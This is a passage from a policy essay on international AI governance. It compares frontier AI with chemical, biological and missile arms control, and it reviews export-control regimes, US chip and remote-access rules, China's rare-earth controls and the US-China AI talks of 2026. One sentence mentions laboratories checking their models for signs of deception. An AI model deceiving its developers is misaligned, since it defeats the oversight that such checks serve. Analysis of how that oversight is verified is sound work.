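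Assad's government chose to drop chlorine from helicopters, mainly to survive a civil war, so the violation was not a failure of capacity. Fighting did keep inspectors away from some sites, and the government used this as an excuse. Inspectors still discovered what had happened, but the treaty's members could not agree on a severe enough penalty.

A permanent member of the Security Council is even better protected from punishment. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017, but Britain holds it responsible for the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack on a former Russian spy in England, which Russia denies. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical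 Attacks* (2026). Such limited sanctions, eight years after the first attack, are unlikely to deter a great power. If an AI agreement left punishment to the Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any penalty against themselves or their friends.

### How far AI resembles a weapon

Frontier AI has something in common with both the easiest and the hardest of these cases.

| Feature | Long-range missiles | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
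|---|---|---|---|
| Countable objects | Silos, submarines, bombers | Few, since a vial can seed a new stock | Chips and data centres, but not copies of a model |
| Civilian use | Little | Most of the equipment | Most of the demand |
| Ownership | Governments | Governments and companies | Mostly companies |
| Speed of change | Years to decades | Years | Months |
| Leaders | Two for most of the Cold War | Hard to know, because work is secret | Two countries and a few companies |
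| Agreement on the danger | Wide | Wide | Disputed |

The best case for the comparison with arms control comes from two agreements that the Soviet Union signed within seven weeks of each other in 1972. Soviet leaders were already preparing to violate the ban on biological weapons, which nobody could check, yet they largely kept to the missile freeze, which American satellites could monitor. Satellites may not explain all of the difference, since a few extra missiles would have gained Moscow little. But the contrast suggests that an agreement doesn't need trustworthy parties if each can count what the other has.

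Arms control agreements have also dealt, in one case or another, with most of the features that make AI hard to control. Nuclear inspectors work mainly in civilian facilities, and before the pandemic the OPCW made about 240 inspections a year at chemical plants, many of them private. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, so nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for AI. States also took time to agree on the danger of nuclear weapons. The missile freeze came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test and ten years after the Cuban missile crisis.

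The best argument against applying the lessons of arms control to AI is that states wanted different things from these weapons than they want from AI. A government keeps nuclear missiles in the hope of never firing them, so a limit saves it money. Companies and ministries use AI every day, and a limit on better models would deprive them of something useful. By 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, so one more missile made little difference. Nobody knows of a comparable level at which more capable AI stops being useful against a rival. The United States found biological weapons easy to renounce partly because its generals saw little use for them, whereas generals do see uses for AI.

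Physical evidence is also weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5% uranium-235 and a weapon about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. The same AI chips can run a model for customers or train a new one, and the trained model fits on a few hard drives. Treaty lists also change slowly, while a list of dangerous AI capabilities would need revising within months. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichok agents to their list until 2019, decades after Soviet chemists invented them.

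A private AI company may resist inspectors who could see its trade secrets, and it can lobby its government against a treaty more freely than a military unit can. But its staff can resign, talk to journalists and move to a competitor, which makes a secret project harder to hide than it was in the Soviet Union.

On balance, the comparison with arms control gives reasonable support to a limit on very large training runs, which need many chips in places that outsiders can find. It gives almost no support to a ban on possessing a dangerous model, which would have the same weakness as the biological convention because any state could hide a copy. The number of chips allowed would also have to fall regularly as algorithms improve, and the missile treaties offer no precedent for a limit that had to tighten every year just to keep the same effect.

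### The military AI talks

Governments are also negotiating over AI built into weapons. States at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have tried to agree on voluntary principles, but support for them has shrunk.

| REAIM summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | no | no |

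The first two counts come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. For A Coruña, in Spain, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 signatories three weeks later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page now lists 45. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from that list. Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, signed.

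The A Coruña text contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, and none of them is legally binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries, according to Dawn. This description fits a binding limit better than it fits the A Coruña text, which a signatory could ignore with few consequences. Several delegates also pointed to tension between the United States and its European allies, which they said had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement. RSIS mentions fears at the time that Washington might annex Greenland, and says the process had lost momentum because of a delay of several months.

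The drafters had also left out the most demanding proposals. The final text adopted two of the five core recommendations made by an international commission set up through the summits. It omitted a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum and a network of experts. RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising, since every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Yet Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may accept a restraint that they announce themselves while refusing to let other states impose or check it.

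Separate talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains.

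Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Because the conference decides by consensus, their opposition was enough to block immediate negotiations. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules at once.

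Of the three causes, strategic value fits the American and Russian positions best. Both countries have the lawyers and engineers to comply with a ban, and their opposition is not yet defection because there is no shared rule to break. A ban would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count drones, but a software update may be all that separates a drone that waits for a human order from one that does not. The two governments may simply dislike limits on a useful weapon, but they could also reasonably doubt that a rival would keep to a ban that nobody could check.

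Supporters of a ban could leave the Geneva forum and write a treaty without the objectors. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after the same consensus rule had produced only weak restrictions. More than 160 states joined and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear an attack by Russia, which kept its mines.

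## What export-control regimes show

A state that stays out of a treaty may still have to buy the restricted technology from someone. Since 1949, supplier states have used this dependence to control access without the buyers' agreement. They do so through export-control regimes, groups that coordinate which sensitive goods their members license for sale abroad.

Members of an export-control regime agree on a list of goods, usually with technical thresholds such as a missile's range or a chip's speed. Each government puts the list into its own law, and companies must ask that government for a licence to export the listed goods. In most regimes, a government that refuses a sale tells the others. Members of the nuclear and missile regimes also promise to consult a government that has refused a sale before approving the same sale themselves. All members must agree to change the list, so a single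 member can block an update.

Notices of refusal matter because a buyer needs only one willing or careless seller. Suppose each supplier independently lets a forbidden sale through one time in ten. A lone supplier stops the buyer 90% of the time, but five together do so only 59% of the time, and twenty only 12%. A regime therefore works best when few countries make the product.

| Regime | Members | Target | Main causes of leaks |
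|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949 to 1994 | 17 at the end | The Soviet bloc and China | Greed and weak enforcement |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1975 | 48 | States that refuse full nuclear inspections | Greed, then strategic choice |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, since 1987 | 35 | Buyers of long-range missiles | Strategic choice, and sellers outside the regime |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 | No named state | Loose rules and weak enforcement |

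### CoCom and the submarine propellers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, tried to keep arms and militarily useful civilian goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. It rested on a "gentlemen's understanding" rather than a treaty, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, and exports of listed goods needed unanimous approval. Members feared a common enemy, and in the early years they also needed American aid, which Washington could cut off if they sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

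Cooperation was weaker where members' fears differed. During the Korean War, members imposed a stricter embargo on China, which ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes as punitive. Britain wanted the trade and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 over American objections. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan brought members closer again, and the United States persuaded them to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, as the National Academies recount.

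The most famous leak began in 1980, when the KGB approached a Japanese trading company in search of machines that could make large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, supplied them, and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the equipment as a simpler model. Kazuo Kumagai, an employee of the trading company, reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the manufacturer's denials. The scandal became public only in 1987.

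*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, reports that the new propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. Analysts still dispute how much the machines contributed, since Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

The companies broke the rules for a sale worth about $17 million, and weak enforcement let them do it. Neither government had decided to help the Soviet navy. Bown (2023) writes that allied governments investigated their own companies after the scandal and found more offences, and that few NATO members seemed to be enforcing their laws adequately.

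CoCom's overall effectiveness is hard to measure. ChinaTalk judges that it worked, and AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites Soviet lobbying against the controls as perhaps the strongest indirect evidence. AFSA also describes a 1975 survey that found 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. If Soviet offices could not use even the machines they had bought, the embargo deserves less credit for Soviet backwardness.

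Marks (2023) adds that the controls were easier to enforce because the two blocs traded little with each other. The United States and China, by contrast, traded more than $500 billion of goods in 2024. Chinese AI companies also make very good use of the hardware they get.

### Nuclear suppliers and the exception for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 in response to India's first nuclear test, with seven founders that included the United States and the Soviet Union. The two rivals worked together to restrict nuclear exports even while the United States was restricting its own exports to the Soviet Union. Neither government wanted more nuclear-armed states, and every supplier wanted to know that competitors would not take the sales it refused.

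Many early leaks of nuclear technology happened because companies wanted the money and governments checked too little, as with the firms that supplied Iraq and A. Q. Khan's network. In 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened the rules by adding a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors, though the five recognised nuclear powers were exempt from this condition.

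In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let members sell civilian nuclear goods to India, although India had nuclear weapons, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept some sites closed to inspectors. The United States pushed for the exception because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American companies hoped for reactor contracts. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members resisted. Any of them could have vetoed the exception, but they gave way under American pressure after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. China later supplied more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that a contract from before it joined the group covered them. The United States disputed this, but the exception it had won for India weakened its position.

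Research on whether nuclear supply controls work is mixed. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that states receiving sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. But in a 2014 history of the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, R. Scott Kemp found that several countries had built basic versions with small teams and little foreign help. Controls should work better on advanced chips than on simple centrifuges, because no small team can build a modern chip factory.

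### Missiles and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Members normally refuse to export any missile that can carry 500 kilograms, about the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. American sanctions on offending companies helped hold the regime together, and members hoped for easier access to each other's space technology.

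The Missile Technology Control Regime had some success. Argentina abandoned the Condor II missile, a project it shared with Egypt and Iraq, in the early 1990s, after suppliers cut off technology and Washington applied pressure. But North Korea, which never joined, sold missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. It needed the money and had no interest in protecting the regime. China's supply of missiles to Pakistan, its partner against India, looks more like a strategic choice. The United States also loosened its own interpretation of the rules in 2020 and began treating many large drones as less sensitive, partly because China was already selling similar ones.

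India's space programme shows roughly how long controls can delay a technology. Under American pressure, Russia cancelled the transfer of cryogenic rocket-engine technology to India in 1993, though it still sold some finished engines. India first flew its own cryogenic engine successfully in January 2014, about two decades later. Cryogenic fuel is badly suited to military missiles because it must stay extremely cold, so many Indians concluded that the United States was protecting its own launch business.

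The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and its members include Russia but not China. They exchange information about exports and refusals, but no member can veto another's sale. They have no common enemy and are united mainly by a general wish to avoid dangerous arms build-ups. Russia can block changes to the control lists, which has made them hard to update since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others responded in 2024 by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology, outside the arrangement.

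Russia has continued to import large quantities of export-controlled goods through third countries. The KSE Institute in Kyiv estimated that Russian imports of goods useful on the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% below pre-invasion levels. Most of these goods were ordinary electronics, which are much easier to resell than a rack of AI chips.

Wassenaar members have also struggled to define which software to control. In 2013 they added certain tools for breaking into computers to their control list. Security researchers objected that the wording might require a licence to warn a foreign colleague about a flaw, and members narrowed it in 2017. A list of dangerous AI models would probably draw similar complaints.

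### How the chip controls grew

No regime of this kind exists for AI chips. The United States acted first and brought in other suppliers later. On 7 October 2022 it blocked companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*). The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) recalls that the policy seemed aggressive and risky at the time, partly because the United States was acting alone.

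In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan announced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The United States had unusual leverage over both countries because it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. Rhodium Group's *All In* interprets US policy as a bet that industry and partners would eventually stop resisting. In December 2024 the United States offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands whose own controls matched American aims, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Allies could therefore restrict their own companies or let the United States do it. American aid had put similar pressure on CoCom's early members.

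The first rules also had technical gaps. Nvidia designed slightly slower chips for China that, according to the Commerce Department, were nearly as good for training AI. Washington extended the controls to a much larger set of chips in October 2023 (CSIS report, republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that officials had underestimated how far developers could get by combining many weaker chips. Officials had also set a limit on chip manufacturing at 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller numbers roughly indicate more advanced processes), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor.

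American policy then changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system called the AI Diffusion Rule. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), officials review applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, including a cap on these sales at half the computing power shipped to American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that the sales give China chips it could not otherwise get, and so help it build better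 frontier models.

### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, often legally. CNAS called this problem unresolved in 2023. The US Bureau of Industry and Security acted on it three years later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. According to Morrison Foerster's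 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the licence requirement by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of past arrangements are open to challenge.

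The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-owned customers are exempt if exporters file reports, which are monthly according to The Next Web's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026). *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company with chips in Southeast Asian data centres, of diverting Nvidia hardware to China.

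Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American licensing system. This threat may improve enforcement, but it also treats partners as suspects. Singapore signed a declaration with Washington on secure supply chains, through the Pax Silica group, the day before the United States announced the rule.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has answered with its own export controls. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for seven rare-earth elements. Manufacturers use two of them, dysprosium and terbium, in magnets for electric cars and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires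 January 10* (2026).

In October 2025 Beijing added five more elements to its export controls and claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift points out that the United States had long used the same method for semiconductors. Beijing paused the October measures for a year after President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea. The threat of those measures had won a concession from Washington, which paused a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries.

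On 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its pause on new rare earth controls, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licences remain in force. A separate pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban runs until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). CoCom's members never imposed controls on a country that could do this much damage to their factories.

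### Effects on Chinese developers

The chip controls had not kept China out of advanced AI by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, and AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* says R1 beat several leading American models using a fraction of the compute. The same article concludes that the controls slowed China's progress overall but pushed its engineers to be more efficient. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

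The evidence from late 2026 is more specific, but much of it is forecasts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI had not released GLM-5.5 in November as planned, and that the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag competitors by up to nine months.

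One source blamed the delay to GLM-5.5 partly on distillation safeguards, which make it harder to train a model on a stronger model's answers. American companies run those safeguards, so this part of the delay is weak evidence about the effect of export controls. The deadline for existing data-centre customers had not yet passed either. Z.AI also released a smaller model in November that it says matches models about three to four times the size. The controls probably do slow Chinese developers, but nobody has cleanly separated their effect from the effects of company safeguards and Chinese improvements in efficiency.

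### Do controls make an agreement easier?

Supporters of controls can argue that with fewer capable states, there are fewer parties to persuade and monitor. A wide gap between leader and follower may also make a pause more durable. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader can break out so quickly that the agreement never holds. In the simplified version, the time a follower needs to catch up is proportional to the leader's head start, so, other things equal, a lag of nine months instead of six would extend the response window from 12 months to 18. Controls also give Washington something to trade, which it would lose if it equalised access before negotiations began.

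A US lead that makes an agreement easier to enforce also makes it less attractive to China, which would be promising to stay behind. Chinese officials have reason to suspect that safety is a pretext when the US also restricts their access to chips to keep its lead. A September column in Jewish World Review cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technological rise. A person quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* thinks publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder.

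Export controls can also push excluded countries to develop their own technology sooner. After the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, India started its own programme and had a working machine by 1991. China has far more money and engineers than India had then, and a larger market for domestic chips. It still lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, which are much harder to copy than a supercomputer assembled from available processors. Controls are therefore likely to delay China's progress, and their value for safety depends on what governments do in the meantime.

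The controls have damaged goodwill, but only to a limited extent so far. Trump and Xi held a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their earlier meetings that year had produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The controls did more damage at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the controls lifted.

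The nuclear precedent suggests that rivals can restrict each other while cooperating to restrict others. The United States and China might both want to keep dangerous AI systems from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. An AI export-control group would need China as a member, because China can make its own AI chips and publish powerful open-weight models. Leaving it out would create the same weakness as leaving North Korea out of a missile-control regime. China is already a capable AI power, so export controls can't prevent it from becoming one.

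### The "chips for safety" bargain

Under a proposal known as "chips for safety", the United States would loosen its controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger AI safety measures in return. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a prominent advocate, calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues, in an interview quoted by Domino Theory, that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so Washington should be willing to compromise on them. According to a summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, he wants an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a joint strategy to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states.

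The trade is appealing because it would offset the unequal burden of a safety rule by giving China something it values. If Chinese chips keep improving, American permission to buy chips will become less valuable to China, which is a reason to trade soon.

Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reject a deal that trades chip controls for cooperation on AI safety. In May 2026 Singer wrote that such a deal ought to be rejected "just as it was rejected in 2024", the year of the Geneva talks. Singer wants a narrow discussion of extreme risks, especially how to test for them, and thinks this is now possible because China has begun to invest more in safety. Two months later, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argued that safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so it takes a sustained desire to solve it, and a half-hearted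 concession to another country won't work. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only to bargain over chips.

Sheehan's argument is strong for work that outsiders can't easily judge, such as how hard a laboratory looks for signs of deception in its models. A government paid to do that work could produce impressive reports while doing little of it. The argument is weaker for limits that inspectors can check by counting. The Soviet Union largely kept to the missile freeze of 1972 without changing its views, and a reluctant China could similarly admit inspectors to its data centres or cap its largest training runs.

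Timing is a more serious difficulty for countable limits. If China abandoned its promises after the chips were delivered, the United States could not recall them. Selling the chips in small batches, each after an inspection, would reduce the risk. So would renting China computing power in a third country, because the supplier could cut it off after a breach. The licences required by the November rule could in principle serve this purpose. Washington has already given away part of what it could trade. When it eased controls on the H200 in January 2026, it set conditions on matters such as sales volumes, military users and remote access, but apparently none on the safety of China's models.

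## Public commitments, private dealings and company pledges

The United States eased its chip controls in January 2026, and in May its treasury secretary announced a safety protocol with Beijing. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI. Predictions of American conduct therefore depend on which of these statements the forecaster believes.

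OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a safety text that their own government has not. A state's public position may therefore differ from what its companies have promised, as well as from what it negotiates privately. A government also cannot report an accident in a laboratory if the laboratory does not disclose it.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Governments often have good reasons to sound different in public and in private. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign counterparts and with legislators, agencies, companies and voters at home. He called the set of agreements that would win enough support at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

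A public commitment can get a negotiator better terms, but one that is too strict prevents an agreement. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how much each must disclose after a serious AI incident, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 10 (full technical detail). American agencies would block anything below 3 as useless and anything above 7 as too revealing to Chinese intelligence. Chinese agencies would accept 1 to 5, so a deal is possible between 3 and 5. If Chinese leaders then promise their public that foreigners will learn very little, their upper limit might fall to 3. The only possible deal is then 3, which suits Beijing if it wants to disclose as little as possible. If the limit falls to 2, no deal is possible.

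Foreign deals can also help leaders at home. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that some officials in each government already wanted the policy it agreed to but had been losing the domestic argument.

A leader may also sign in good faith and then fail to win approval. Putnam called this "involuntary defection". The term fits awkwardly with the definition of defection used here, because the legislature, rather than the negotiator, chose the failure. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway and never submitted it to the Senate.

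Both sides of the AI talks have divisions of this kind, and a government that seems to say one thing and do another sometimes has two departments doing different things. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee describes Chinese AI companies that want American chips and security officials who fear depending on them. Paul Triolo thinks the easing of tensions will not last unless both presidents restrain hardliners at home. On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the AI talks, while the Commerce Department writes the chip controls. Asked in May about reports that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, Bessent said he knew nothing of the approvals and that Commerce would make such decisions.

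### When public words bind

A public promise can bind a leader because voters or party colleagues may punish the leader for backing down. James Fearon called these penalties "audience costs" in 1994. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought less of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Leaders usually leave themselves room to retreat, and the public may care more about the outcome than about consistency.

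Public statements can also limit a government's ability to cooperate. A president who has told supporters that any international control of AI is a foreign plot will find it harder to sign even a modest limit later. Secrecy helps because leaders can make a concession without first defending it at home. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 partly by promising privately to remove American missiles from Turkey. An open trade would have angered NATO allies and critics in Congress. The Soviet government kept the promise secret, and the United States removed the missiles by the following April. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) uses a formal model to show that private threats can work for a similar reason, since the other side can give way without public humiliation.

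Secret promises also have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot hold anyone to them, and a new government may not know about them. Kennedy's circle did not tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson about the missile trade, so he became president with a misleading account of how the crisis had ended. Secrecy also suits some AI commitments better than others. Two governments could quietly agree on what to tell each other after an accident, but they could hardly keep a limit on frontier training secret, because the companies doing the training would have to know about it.

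### Ratifying without meaning to comply

Some governments make public promises that they never intend to keep. Oona Hathaway, a law professor, compared the human-rights records of 166 countries over several decades in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). Countries that had ratified a treaty often had no better records than similar countries that had not, and some had worse ones. Hathaway argued that ratifying a treaty lets a government express support for a principle, which relieves the pressure to act on it. Where monitoring is weak, a government that ratifies faces few consequences for failing to comply. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied that the data might be misleading, because a treaty can bring more abuses to light without causing more of them.

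Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) is more hopeful. It distinguishes sincere ratifiers from "strategic" ones, which join because their neighbours have joined and because the praise comes at once while the burdens come later, perhaps under another government. Some states that share a treaty's aims also stay out for domestic legal or political reasons, so a failure to ratify can be as misleading about a state's aims as ratification. Simmons found that treaties did the most good in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, because citizens there had both a reason to invoke the treaty and some chance of succeeding. Even an insincere ratification can therefore constrain a government once courts and activists start to use the treaty.

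Most AI agreements would not have this effect, because they are voluntary declarations that citizens cannot enforce in court. But a rival's broken promise on frontier AI would threaten other states directly, while they have little reason to retaliate when a foreign government mistreats its own people. Insincere signatures would probably be about as common on an AI treaty as on a human-rights treaty if nobody could check compliance, and rarer if rivals could check and respond.

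### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments had last held direct talks on AI safety in May 2024, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. They returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Anthropic had recently given a few organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and officials in both governments were alarmed. Lee writes that Beijing first dismissed the model's abilities as American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed.

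On 14 May Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models. He also said the two would not be holding such talks if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue but did not mention a protocol.

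Neither side's account of that summit was reliable on its own. The White House also claimed that the leaders had confirmed a shared goal of removing North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). People in each country also heard an explanation for the AI talks that flattered their own side, which makes a concession easier to accept at home. Bessent credited the American lead, while Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing that lead, according to Asia Times (2026).

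On 7 September, a Chinese spokesperson who was asked about imminent talks said only that China and the United States were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯 (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*). The next day, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless.

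Yet on 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the notices would work. China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

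Two days after Bessent made the proposal, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, sees the episode as an early sign that the administration's public stance and private diplomacy do not fully match.

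Late on 25 September the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both measures but used the term "AI". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

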